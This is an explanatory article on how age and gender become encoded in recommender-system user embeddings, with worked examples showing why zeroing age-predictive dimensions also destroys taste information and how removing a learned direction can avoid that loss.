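# Sensitive attributes and preferences in the same embedding: why removing age also removes taste, and how the two can be separated

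## User embeddings, sensitive attributes and the reasons for removing them

A recommender system predicts which films, songs or products a person will choose, mostly from what that person and other people chose before. Most current systems represent users and items as lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings, and compare a user's list with an item's. User embeddings are meant to capture taste, but a classifier can often infer a user's age or gender from them, even when the recommender never had either as an input. Age and gender are examples of sensitive attributes, personal traits that a system should not use or reveal. They are hard to remove from the embeddings because the numbers that reveal them also help to predict what the person will like.

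For example, a film service might build its user embeddings only from which films each user rated and how highly. An analyst there has the ages of a few thousand users from a survey. Out of a hundred dimensions (the single numbers in the embedding), she finds the dozen that differ most between younger and older users and sets them to zero for everybody. A classifier that used to predict age from the embeddings now does little better than guessing. But the recommendations have also become worse for both younger and older users, because those dimensions also separated people who love westerns from people who love horror films.

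The analyst is invented, but Bobadilla, González-Prieto and colleagues (2020) did something close to the first half of her work in *Deep Learning feature selection to unhide demographic recommender systems factors*. They used a version of MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings that also records users' age, gender and occupation, with 100,000 ratings by 943 users. They gave each user an embedding of 100 dimensions and trained a small neural network to tell users under 40 from the rest. To construct a typical young user, they started from a blank embedding and adjusted its numbers until the network classified it as young. They constructed a typical older user the same way. The dimensions on which these two artificial users differed most were the best indicators of age, and at least one of them was also among the best indicators of gender. Bobadilla and colleagues wanted to explain recommendations,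 so they did not zero the dimensions or measure the effect of doing so.

### How an embedding becomes a recommendation

The usual way to compare a user with an item is the dot product, which multiplies their embeddings number by number and adds the results. Suppose a user has the embedding (0.9, 0.2, 0.7), film A has (0.8, 0.1, 0.9) and film B has (0.9, 0.9, 0.1).

- Film A scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 1.37.
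- Film B scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 1.06.

The system ranks A above B. A film scores high when it has large values in the dimensions where the user does, and B would rank first if the third dimension were zero. Nobody chooses what a dimension stands for. Training adjusts all the numbers together until the scores fit the ratings, so a single dimension may combine several traits. Bobadilla and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one dimension encodes "female and young" and another encodes "female and likes musicals".

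Large platforms share user embeddings across many systems. *Mosaic* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains a set of dedicated user models and passes their embeddings to other systems as ready-made inputs. An improvement in the embeddings can then benefit retrieval (picking candidate items), ranking and integrity tasks. YouTube similarly computes a user embedding in the background, stores it, and supplies it to retrieval and several ranking models. *TokenMinds* (Liu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system had already run on all of YouTube's traffic for more than nine months. The engineering case for reuse is strong because each downstream team benefits from a big model without having to run it. But any trait encoded in the embedding also reaches these downstream systems, whose builders may never have thought about age or gender.

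### Measuring what an embedding reveals and how well it recommends

To find out whether a user's embedding reveals a trait such as age, researchers train a probe, a classifier that predicts the trait from the embedding. They train it on users whose trait they know and test it on other users. The probe can be a linear model or a small neural network.

Accuracy alone is a poor way to score a probe, because always guessing the most common group can be right much of the time. The version of MovieLens-1M used in *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues, 2024) has 4,331 men and 1,709 women, so a "probe" that ignores the embedding and always answers "man" is right 71.7% of the time. Always guessing the most common of the data set's seven age bands is right 34.7% of the time, according to *Privacy and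 Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (2018). *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the films the system recommended could infer gender on MovieLens-1M with up to 76.4% accuracy, and age band with up to 46.5%. The gender figure is higher, but it beats the constant guess by less than five points, compared with about twelve for age.

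Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of men that the probe identifies correctly with the share of women that it identifies correctly. A probe that always answers "man" gets all of the men right and none of the women, so it scores 50%. With more groups, the score expected from guessing is lower, at one in seven for seven age bands. On this measure, Escobedo and colleagues recovered gender at 69.8% from the embeddings of an ordinary film recommender and at 67.0% from those of a music recommender. *LEGO* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) got between 71% and 76% on MovieLens-1M with three different recommenders. These scores are well above chance but far from certainty about any one person.

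The other common measure is AUC ("area under the curve"). If the probe scores a randomly chosen woman and a randomly chosen man on how likely each is to be a woman, AUC is the chance that the woman gets the higher score. At 0.5 the probe does no better than chance, and at 1.0 it ranks every pair correctly. An advantage of AUC is that it doesn't require a cut-off between "man" and "woman". An attacker can reverse the probe's answers, so a value below 0.5 does not indicate extra safety.

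A high score on any of these measures proves a leak, but a low score can also mean that the probe was bad. Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, warn that a probe which has memorised its training users may classify new users more or less at random. It then scores 0.5 even though a better probe could still detect the trait.

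To measure recommendation quality, researchers hide some of the items that each user chose, ask the system for its top ten, and check which hidden items appear. Recall at 10 is, in its basic form, the share of hidden items that appear. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also depends on how high they rank. A hidden item at rank r scores 1/log₂(r + 1) points, which is 1 at rank one, 0.5 at rank three and about 0.29 at rank ten. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a perfect ranking a score of 1. These scores are mainly useful for comparisons within one study. For the same type of recommender on MovieLens-1M, Escobedo and colleagues report an NDCG of 62.7% and Yu and colleagues report 4.4%, presumably because the two teams set up their tests differently.

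Read side by side, the two kinds of measure show what a removal method buys and what it costs. When Escobedo and colleagues trained their film recommender to hide gender with an existing method, balanced accuracy fell from 69.8% to 59.1%. NDCG fell from 62.7% to 61.2%, and recall from 8.2% to 7.8%. Yu and colleagues compared several methods on the same recommender, and the spread is striking:

| Treatment of the embeddings (MovieLens-1M, gender) | Balanced accuracy of the probe | NDCG at 10 |
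|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 4.10% |
| Random noise added | 55.3% | 0.97% |
| LEGO, which targets the information about gender | 47.5% | 3.97% |

Adding noise reduced the recommender's quality by three quarters, while the targeted method reduced it by about 3% and hid gender better. Most of the quality lost to noise was therefore unrelated to hiding gender.

### Why remove the trait at all

Privacy is the most direct reason. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, list advertisers, banks, insurance companies and criminals among those who might want to infer a trait that a user has kept private. Such an attacker trains a classifier on users who have disclosed the trait. Roy and colleagues worked from ratings rather than embeddings, and found that the classifier did better when they also gave it the number of films each user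 had rated in stereotypically male and female genres. Yu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the embeddings and some users' traits, but not the rest of the model. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites work in which recommender embeddings leaked private attributes after being transferred to another system.

Data protection law offers limited help in removing sensitive traits from user embeddings. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and similar American laws let people demand the deletion of their personal data. But *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a trait was never in the training data, so there is no record to delete, and retraining the model from scratch would only produce the trait again. A company that wants to remove it has to change the embeddings or the way it trains them.

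Other researchers care more about how the system treats people than about who can read the embedding. If an embedding has no statistical relation to gender, then gender cannot influence what the system does with it. Vassøy and colleagues call this goal neutral representation and distinguish it from recommendation parity, where the recommendations do not vary with the group. In theory, a perfectly neutral embedding guarantees parity. An embedding that still reveals gender can be acceptable to someone who wants only parity, as long as the recommendations are alike across groups, but not to someone who wants privacy.

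A further worry is that embeddings can encode stereotypes about items as well as users. A podcast's embedding, for example, can lie much closer to those of male listeners than to those of female ones. Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias*, looked for this in a production model at Spotify, using 19,000 users, half of them women, and about 31,000 podcasts. They focused on true crime, which draws more women, and sport, which draws more men. A linear probe identified the gender of 99.3% of the test users when gender was among the model's inputs, and about 82% when it was not. Removing gender from the inputs reduced the measured association between the two genres and the two genders by only about a fifth. Beattie and colleagues worry that other systems that take these embeddings as input could repeat or amplify the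 association. A woman might then see less sport because women in general listen to less of it.

### Are group differences in taste a bias or a preference?

The case for equal recommendations depends partly on how far the data can be trusted. Vassøy and colleagues give the example of a service that recommends careers. Its records may show men and women entering different occupations, but many of those occupations are more balanced today than they once were. On this view, the data exaggerate the difference, and a system that reproduces them will steer people back into the old pattern. In fields where the differences have been steadier, they add, it may make more sense to trust the data and make sure the system works equally well for each group.

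*Beyond Parity* (2017) argues for the second view. It holds that demographic parity, which requires groups to receive similar outcomes on average, is appropriate only when preferences are unrelated to the trait. In recommendation they often are related, so enforcing parity "may significantly damage the quality of recommendations". *Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering* (2020) makes the same argument, but says parity fits only where preferences have no "legitimate relationship" to the trait. Its argument therefore depends largely on which relationships count as legitimate, and we can't determine that from a correlation in the data.

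Men and women differ greatly in their taste in films, at least. Roy and colleagues asked 630 people how much they liked each of 21 genres. Among those who liked action films very much or extremely, the odds of being a man were 5.4 times as high as among those who did not like them at all, after adjustment for the other genres. The ratio was 4.9 for war films and about 0.4 for drama and romance. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and email, and nearly half were students, so the exact ratios may not hold for the general public. A survey also cannot show where a taste came from. Roy and colleagues mention hormones, marketing and social norms as possible causes, and anyone who thinks marketing is the main one has a reason to call even a sincere preference a product of bias.

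The argument for removing sensitive attributes is much stronger for jobs than for films. A career service that shows women fewer engineering jobs can cost them income. It also means few women apply, and the next round of data reflects this. Someone who asks for a romance and gets a war film loses only an evening, but the substitution doesn't seem to help anyone. For entertainment, the sensible default is probably to follow the tastes people show.

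However, a recommender can serve a user's tastes without knowing their gender or age. If a woman loves war films, her ratings already show it, and her gender would only mislead the system. *Gender In Gender Out* (2022) found that giving a recommender such attributes can even do harm when its recommendations are judged on variety and catalogue coverage as well as accuracy. Privacy also remains a reason to remove these attributes, whichever side is right about the data. A sixty-year-old man may want more musicals recommended to him but not want an insurer to infer his age from that taste.

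## How age and gender enter embeddings that were never given them

Age and gender get into user embeddings through the choices people make. A film service may offer thousands of films but store only fifty or a hundred numbers per user, so training has to summarise each user's choices. The most useful summaries are patterns that run through the choices of many users, for example that people who watch one war film tend to watch others. Statisticians call such a pattern a factor. If a factor is strong enough to be stored, and older and younger people tend to score differently on it, a user's score also gives a clue to their age.

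### A worked example with four users

Suppose a service has four films, A to D, and four users. A 1 means that the user chose the film.

| User | A | B | C | D | Score on first factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Older 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Younger 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.60 |
| Younger 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.37 |

The recommender gets only the ones and zeros. It first subtracts each film's average (0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5), which leaves each user's difference from the average. The row for Older 1 becomes (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, −0.5).

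The next step is to find the single pattern that reproduces the whole table with the smallest sum of squared errors. The pattern consists of one score per user and one weight per film, and the estimate for each choice is the film's average plus score × weight × a scaling constant. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, gives the user scores in the last column, film weights of 0.60, 0.37, −0.37 and −0.60, and a scaling constant of 1.62. For Older 2 and film A, the estimate is 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.60 × 1.62, or about 1.08, and the true value is 1. For Younger 1 and film A, the estimate is about −0.08, and the true value is 0.

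After the subtraction, the squares of all the numbers in the table add up to 3.5. The first factor accounts for 2.62 of this, or about 75% of the variation in choices. It also separates the age groups perfectly, since both older users have positive scores and both younger users have negative ones. The calculation used no ages, only the tendency of A and B to be chosen together, and of C and D to be chosen together, which is also how the age groups differ in this small population.

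The second factor accounts for about 14% of the variation and separates the two users who chose three films from the two who chose only two. Each pair has one older and one younger user, so this factor contains no information about age.

Whether an embedding encodes a trait depends on how strongly the trait correlates with taste. Suppose the same four people had made the same choices, but the first and third were the older ones. The factors would stay the same, because they depend only on the choices. But only the third factor, which accounts for the remaining 11% of the variation, would separate the age groups. A recommender that kept only two numbers per user would drop that factor, and a linear probe could no longer tell the groups apart without error.

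Most recommenders adjust their embeddings gradually instead of solving for the factors directly, and a factor can end up spread over several dimensions. But they still have to reproduce many choices from a few numbers, so they also tend to capture broad patterns over narrow ones.

### Weak clues add up

Films A and D divide the generations completely, which real films almost never do. But many weak clues together can predict age or gender almost as well. Suppose 30% of women and 20% of men choose a film. Learning that someone chose it raises the odds that the person is a woman by a factor of 1.5. Ten such choices would raise the odds by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, if they were independent of one another.

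Someone who has watched nine romances will probably watch a tenth, so the tenth adds little evidence about their gender, but their taste in other genres can add more. In the survey by Roy and colleagues, liking adventure films, liking comedies and liking crime films were each associated with being a man, even after adjustment for all the other genres, with odds ratios between 3.6 and 3.9 for strong liking. An embedding that summarises a person's taste across genres can therefore reveal more about their gender than any one genre would.

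### Evidence that differences in taste are the source

If this account is right, an ordinary recommender should reveal less about group membership as the groups' tastes become more alike. Researchers can't adjust real users' tastes to test this cleanly, so Vassøy and colleagues used simulated users, as part of a wider study of how embeddings relate to recommendations. Their standard data sets had 4,000 users and 4,000 items, with 30% of the users in a minority group. They tested fifty levels of overlap between the two groups' tastes, from none to complete.

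The ordinary recommender in this test was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a user's list of choices into a short embedding and then tries to reconstruct the list. A classifier could identify a user's group perfectly from the recommendations alone when the groups' tastes overlapped little, but it did no better than chance when they overlapped almost completely. Vassøy and colleagues also used a simpler test that guessed a user's group from how popular the recommended items were with the minority. Its AUC rose almost linearly with the AUC of a probe on the embeddings. They concluded that the ordinary model encodes and passes on most of the group difference in its data. Only the setting for taste changed, so this is good causal evidence, although simulated tastes are much tidier than real ones.

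In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) studied how gender, age and occupation build up in real users' embeddings during training. They gave each of the 6,040 users in MovieLens-1M a 50-dimensional embedding learned from film ratings. Their method treats each rating as a link in a graph, and trains the embeddings so that the user's embedding plus the rating's embedding is close to the film's. They then searched for the weighted sum of the user embedding's dimensions and the weighted sum of the three traits that correlated most strongly with each other.

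Such a search will always find some correlation, so Guo and colleagues repeated it 100 times with the traits shuffled among the users. The strongest real correlations were about three times as high as the shuffled ones, and about 1.5 times as high after 300 passes through the data as after five. So the embeddings reflected users' traits more as the model learned more about their ratings, which the factor account predicts. The analysis pooled the three traits, so its results can't be attributed to age or gender alone.

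A taste recorded in a model is easy to mistake for a personal trait such as gender. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) used an autoencoder to describe a shopping recommender's representation with 50 features, and had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 label each feature from the products that activated it most. Six features responded to products such as women's clothing, lingerie and shoes, and the paper describes them as evidence of a "gender sensitive axis". But the labels came from products rather than customers, and the six features record an interest in women's clothing. Most people with that interest are probably women, and a recommender that never received gender may have no separate feature for it.

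### Training the same model with and without gender

When Beattie and colleagues left gender out of the inputs to Spotify's podcast model, a linear probe still identified gender correctly for about 82% of users. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the probe kept about two thirds of the advantage over guessing that it had when gender was included.

The model's other user features, some of which may have been related to gender, are unlikely to be the main reason for the 82%. In a second test, Beattie and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the top three podcasts in each user's listening history and trained a classifier to predict the user's gender from the average. The classifier was right 82.9% of the time when the model had been trained without gender and 83.2% when the model had been trained with it. It used only information about which podcasts a person listened to, and it matched the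 probe on the full user embedding.

The podcasts' embeddings reflected the gender balance of their audiences, because training moves a podcast's embedding closer to those of its listeners. Beattie and colleagues applied the probe they had trained on users to podcasts. With gender left out of the model, the probe classified as male 30% of podcasts whose audiences were about half men, 75% of those with about 70% men, and 90% of those with about 80% men. The 30% figure suggests that the probe leaned towards "female" when applied to podcasts, so the trend is more trustworthy than the percentages themselves.

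Beattie and colleagues also plotted the embeddings along the direction in which they varied most. This direction nearly matched the difference between the average man and the average woman, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match) even when the model was trained without gender. However, they computed the direction from only 400 users, chosen because their embeddings were the most typically male or female, so gender was almost bound to be the largest difference among them. Although the result resembles the first factor of the four-user example, it doesn't show that gender is the main way in which Spotify's listeners differ.

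The association between genre and gender fell by only about a fifth, and most of that drop may be a change of scale. The scores of all the sport and true crime podcasts moved closer together, and relative to their spread, the gap between the two genres hardly changed, from 1.81 standard deviations to 1.78.

Even if a recommender is never given a user's age or gender, its embedding can still pick them up from the user's behaviour. A company could delete the most revealing choices, but the recommender learns taste from those same choices. The data may become more revealing over time. If a service recommends sport mainly to men, it will record more men listening to sport and then train on those records. Beattie's dissertation *Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation Algorithms*, which also covers age, examines how retraining can reinforce the association in this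 way.

### Recommendation lists and language models

Keeping the embeddings secret does not fully protect users, because the recommendations carry some of the same information. In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Hayder (2026) tested an attacker who can see only a user's list of recommended films. The test used two film data sets in the form of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, such as a user and a film. From ten recommended films, the attack identified gender correctly for 71% of users on both data sets, compared with 51% to 52% from ten random films.

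The lists clearly contain information about gender, but the experiment can't show whether it came from users' behaviour. The graphs included links from users to their demographic traits, so the recommender may have received gender directly. The MovieLens result is also weak, since always answering "man" would have done about as well.

Hayder also tried to protect users by replacing some of the recommended films with random ones. On the Yahoo data set, replacing seven films out of ten reduced the attack's accuracy only from 71% to 66%, so the three remaining recommendations evidently revealed most of what the whole list did. The same change reduced the model's total score for the list by 45%.

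Language models can produce group differences without a user embedding. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) asked three models to pick ten posts out of a hundred. The posts came from a set of 10,000 on Twitter/X by 1,000 people who had reported their age and other traits in a survey. When given only the text, the models over-represented authors aged 65 and over by 3.5 percentage points and under-represented those aged 25 to 34 by 2.7.

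Much of this seems to come from subject matter. The models strongly preferred posts about news and social issues, which made up 49% of the posts by authors over 65 and 15% of those by authors under 25. Telling the models the authors' demographic traits, in addition to the text and figures such as likes and follower counts, changed little. But adjusting for topic, length and tone reduced the typical association between a trait and selection by only about a third, and the preference for the oldest authors remained. The study concerns people who write posts rather than people who receive recommendations, but in both cases the system favours a kind of content that is correlated with age.

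If the data are the source, another possible remedy is to balance them. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu, 2026) fine-tuned the language model Llama-3-8B to recommend films from a user's viewing history. In one version, half of the training examples came from women, who made up 28% of the users. In another, half came from users aged 35 or over. The paper tested each version by giving it the same history twice and changing only the description of the user, for example from male to female.

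| Training data | Hidden film in the top ten | Overlap between the two lists |
|---|---|---|
| Original, tested on gender | 12.5% | 0.81 |
| Balanced by gender | 11.3% | 0.79 |
| Original, tested on age | 12.5% | 0.84 |
| Balanced by age | 12.4% | 0.85 |

The overlap is the number of films on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so 0.81 means that about nine films in ten stayed the same. Balancing by gender made the recommendations worse and slightly more sensitive to the description. Balancing by age had little effect on quality or sensitivity. These results make sense if group tastes are the source, because balancing changes how many examples each group supplies but not what its members chose.

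The experiment is weaker evidence about gender than it may appear. In a closely related version of the model, rewording the request changed the lists more (an overlap of 0.75) than adding a gender did. Goksu and colleagues trained each version only once, and they tested how the model responds to a trait stated in the prompt rather than one hidden in an embedding.

### Does it matter that declared attributes add little?

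One experiment seems to be evidence against a close link between taste and gender or age. If the link were close, giving a recommender these attributes should improve its predictions. *Gender In Gender Out* added one attribute at a time to a factorisation machine, a recommender that can take user attributes as extra inputs, and compared each version with the same model without attributes. The table gives NDCG for lists of fifty items.

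| Data set | Users | No attribute | With gender | With age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 845 | 8.9% | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| MovieLens-1M | 5,755 | 7.4% | 7.3% | 7.2% |
| LastFM (music) | 836 | 19.9% | 20.8% | not available |

Adding the attributes improved results on the two small data sets, by 17% in the best case, and slightly worsened them on the large one. This is possibly because the model can't estimate patterns of taste well from the behaviour of only a few users, so a declared attribute adds information it lacks. Three data sets are too few to confirm this. On MovieLens-1M, the only attribute that helped was the user's state of residence, which is hard to explain by taste and suggests that differences of a few percent may be noise.

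Adding declared age as an input also narrowed the range of films recommended on MovieLens-1M, from 1,988 different films across all users to 1,583. Perhaps the model was recommending more of the films popular with each user's age group.

An attribute can add little to predictions of taste either because it is unrelated to taste or because the viewing history already contains the information it would add. The result on the large data set therefore doesn't establish that gender hardly matters for predicting taste, or that removing it from the embeddings would barely reduce accuracy.

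*Gender In Gender Out* does not settle which of the two applies. The researchers tried to predict users' gender from recommendation lists made without it, and report that their classifier beat a constant guess on every data set. They used macro-averaged F1, which weights each gender equally and so gives a constant guess a low score. On MovieLens-1M, the constant guess scored 0.42 and the classifier 0.50, but a coin toss for each user would score about 0.47. On the LastFM data, the classifier scored 0.49, which a coin toss would match. By this test, the lists contain almost no information about gender.

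Gender is harder to recover from lists than from embeddings, though, and probes by Escobedo and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues recovered it from MovieLens-1M embeddings at well above chance. Their recommenders were different from those that gained no benefit from declared gender, but the data set was the same. The second reason therefore fits better, at least for films. In the four-user example too, adding a column for age would give the recommender no new information, because the sign of the first factor already gives the age group. But that factor also holds three quarters of the variation in what people chose, so the small benefit from adding age doesn't show how much would be lost by removing it.

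## Why setting age-predictive dimensions to zero also removes preferences

The analyst at the film service set a dozen of her hundred dimensions to zero, and her recommendations got worse. Part of the loss came from zeroing individual dimensions, which have no fixed meaning in most recommenders, and she could have avoided it by removing the age information another way. Another part came from a real correlation between age and taste, so a better choice of dimensions would not have prevented it. Her probe may also have selected some dimensions only because they record tastes that older users share.

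### One recommender, many possible sets of dimensions

When a recommender scores items by the dot product, training does not determine what information each dimension holds. In the earlier example, we can rotate the first two dimensions by 45 degrees for the user and both films. The new first dimension is then (first − second)/√2, and the new second dimension is (first + second)/√2.

| | Original | Rotated |
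|---|---|---|
| User | (0.9, 0.2, 0.7) | (0.49, 0.78, 0.7) |
| Film A | (0.8, 0.1, 0.9) | (0.49, 0.64, 0.9) |
| Film B | (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | (0, 1.27, 0.1) |
| Score of film A | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Score of film B | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Score of film B with the second dimension at zero | 0.88 | 0.07 |

The scores stay the same because a dot product depends only on the lengths of the two embeddings and the angle between them, and a rotation changes neither. So the two versions recommend the same films. But setting the second dimension to zero lowers film B's score by 0.18 points in one version and 0.99 in the other.

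*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) discusses this freedom to change embeddings without changing scores. It covers matrix factorisation, the standard way of learning user and item embeddings from a table of choices. If a set of embeddings solves the training problem, rotating all of them together gives another solution. Under one common training objective, the scale of each dimension is also arbitrary. Multiplying a dimension by ten for all users and dividing it by ten for all items leaves every score unchanged, which *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), a reply to the paper, accepts. *Recommendations with Sparse Comparison Data* (2025) gives the general case for a model that learns from users' choices between pairs of items. Any invertible linear change to the user embeddings leaves the scores unchanged if the item embeddings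 get the matching inverse change.

So the analyst's list of the dozen dimensions that differ most between older and younger users is partly an accident of training. Rescaling the dimensions could reorder the list, and rotating them could produce a quite different list, without changing any recommendations. She can correct for scale by dividing each difference by the dimension's standard deviation, but this doesn't correct for rotation.

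The argument is weaker for neural recommenders that apply a separate nonlinear function to each dimension, because rotating the embeddings would change the scores. Even in these models, nothing in ordinary training pushes a dimension to align with age.

### A worked example with four dimensions

Suppose an embedding has four uncorrelated dimensions, each with a variance of 1. Whitening, which rescales and rotates embeddings, can put almost any embedding into this form. A user's age score is a weighted sum of their four numbers, with weights a = (0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1). Their taste for westerns is another weighted sum, with weights b = (0.7, −0.7, 0.1, −0.1).

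The squared weights of a and of b each add up to 1, so the correlation between the two scores is the dot product of a and b, which is 0.49 − 0.49 + 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. Age and a taste for westerns are therefore uncorrelated, although both depend mainly on the first two dimensions.

The analyst could set those two dimensions to zero, or she could remove the direction a by multiplying it by the user's age score and subtracting the result from the embedding. For a user at (2, 0, 1, 0), whose age score is 1.5, she would subtract 1.5 × (0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1).

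| Treatment | Embedding | Age score | Westerns score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Dimensions 1 and 2 set to zero | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Direction a removed | (0.95, −1.05, 0.85, −0.15) | 0 | 1.5 |

The same holds across all users. In this example, the variance of a weighted sum is the sum of its squared weights, so zeroing the first two dimensions leaves 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 of the variance of either score. This removes 98% of the information about both age and westerns. Removing the direction a instead removes all of the information about age and none of the information about westerns, so the whole loss of taste was avoidable in this case.

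### How real embeddings spread a trait over their dimensions

In the example, two dimensions hold nearly all the information about age, but real embeddings may spread a trait across more dimensions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined this for gender in *Making Users Indistinguishable*. They trained LightGCN, a recommender that treats users and items as linked points in a graph, on two versions of MovieLens and a large set of music listening records, giving each user a 16-dimensional embedding. For every dimension, they drew one histogram for women and one for men. They describe the two distributions as similar in shape and different mainly in position, with some overlap.

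Several dimensions together can give a clear signal even when the two groups' histograms overlap heavily in each one. In a rerun of these experiments, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Reproducibility Companion Paper* that a neural network probe predicted gender on MovieLens-1M with an AUC of 0.81. If we assume for simplicity that the 16 dimensions are uncorrelated and bell-shaped and that gender is spread evenly over them, the average man and the average woman would differ by only 0.31 standard deviations in each dimension, and their histograms would overlap by 88%.

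Under the same assumptions, we can work out how zeroing would affect a trait and a taste that are both spread evenly across the dimensions.

| Dimensions set to zero (of 16) | AUC for gender | Variance of the taste kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.77 | 75% |
| 8 | 0.73 | 50% |
| 12 | 0.67 | 25% |
| 15 | 0.59 | 6% |

Zeroing works poorly here because it removes half of the taste information before the probe gets much worse at predicting age. Real embeddings probably spread age and taste less evenly across dimensions, so choosing the dimensions carefully should work somewhat better.

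Li and colleagues instead adjusted all the dimensions together, after training. One of their methods moves the women's distribution and the men's distribution towards each other without changing their shapes. On MovieLens-1M with LightGCN, it reduced the neural network probe's AUC from 0.71 to 0.52, while NDCG at 10, a measure of recommendation quality, fell slightly from 46.7% to 46.6%. The method hid gender less well in the rerun on the same data and recommender, where AUC fell only from 0.81 to 0.72 and NDCG again fell slightly, from 40.3% to 39.7%.

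The other method pulls individual women and men together, which squeezed each group's histogram into a narrow spike. These histograms can be misleading. In the original experiments, the neural network probe then did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.51, but XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees, reached 0.99 because the two spikes were in slightly different places. Recommendations also got worse, because users with different tastes now had nearly the same embedding.

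Both methods penalize moving embeddings far from where they started. *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to traits with more than two categories and found that this penalty did not protect the recommendations well. The paper replaced it with a penalty on changes in the model's output. This makes sense because a small shift can reorder a whole list if many films differ along that direction, and even a large shift has no effect if no film has a component in that direction.

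### Deleting dimensions from face embeddings

The most direct tests of deleting trait-predictive dimensions come from face recognition, where a system compares the embeddings of two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. These embeddings have to preserve identity, just as a recommender's embeddings have to preserve taste.

*Suppressing Gender and Age in Face Templates Using Incremental Variable Elimination* (2019) introduced a method much like the analyst's. It trains decision trees to predict gender or age, deletes the dimensions the trees rely on most, and repeats. The paper reported that this could often hide both traits well with negligible loss of recognition ability.

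Later results were much less favourable. *Multi-IVE* (Melzi, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to sex, age and ethnicity together and compared it with deleting dimensions in random order. On 512-dimensional embeddings from ArcFace, a widely used face model, the two orders gave the same results for both recognition and trait prediction. After about 400 deletions, a classifier still identified sex correctly 85% of the time and chose the correct one of three age bands 60% of the time. Deleting another hundred dimensions roughly tripled the recognition error rate. The targeted order was no better than the random one on two other face models either.

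Melzi and colleagues then rotated the embeddings with principal component analysis, which orders the new dimensions (the principal components) by how much the embeddings vary along them. This time, deleting dimensions in the targeted order hid the traits better than deleting them in random order, but it also damaged recognition more. By the end, the recognition error rate was 34.5%. Protecting the first five components from deletion kept it at 13.6% but raised average accuracy in predicting the traits from 42.8% to 48.7%. The different outcome after rotation fits the argument that the original dimensions were arbitrary. Even after the rotation, though, the components that revealed sex, age and ethnicity were also useful for telling people apart.

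A fair comparison needs to hold leakage constant, as *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) does for gender. The paper measures leakage by the balanced accuracy of the strongest of several probes, and recognition by the share of matching pairs of photographs that the system accepts when it wrongly accepts one non-matching pair in a thousand.

| Face embedding | Balanced accuracy for gender | Matching pairs accepted |
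|---|---|---|
| Original, 512 dimensions | 96.0% | 97.6% |
| First 128 principal components | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| 128 components left after deleting those most predictive of gender | 75.2% | 90.2% |
| First 42 principal components | 70.7% | 92.0% |
| TEMPER | at most 52.5% | 82.4% |

Targeted deletion hid gender much better than keeping the first 128 components did. But keeping only the first 42, which required no information about gender, hid it better than targeted deletion and also allowed more people to be recognised. Over most of the leakage range that Öztürk and colleagues tested, untargeted reductions like these did at least as well as every version of targeted deletion, with three exceptions.

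TEMPER, the paper's own method, learns new weighted combinations of the dimensions instead of choosing among existing ones. When leakage had to be as low as TEMPER's, the best version of targeted deletion accepted only 15.7% of matching pairs, so most of the damage from deletion was avoidable. The figures may not carry over to recommenders, partly because a person's identity determines their gender, whereas their taste in films does not.

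### When age and taste are correlated

Age and taste could be separated perfectly in the westerns example because they were uncorrelated. Suppose a taste for musicals lies along c = (0.7, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1) in the same four dimensions. Its correlation with age is the dot product of a and c, which is 0.49 + 0.07 + 0.07 + 0.01 = 0.64. Age accounts for 0.64², or 41%, of the variance in this taste, so removing the direction a leaves 59%. Zeroing the first two dimensions leaves 0.7² + 0.1², or 50%.

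| Taste | Weights | Correlation with age | Kept after zeroing dimensions 1 and 2 | Kept after removing direction a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westerns | (0.7, −0.7, 0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 2% | 100% |
| Musicals | (0.7, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1) | 0.64 | 50% | 59% |
| Documentaries | (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.7) | 0.28 | 98% | 92% |

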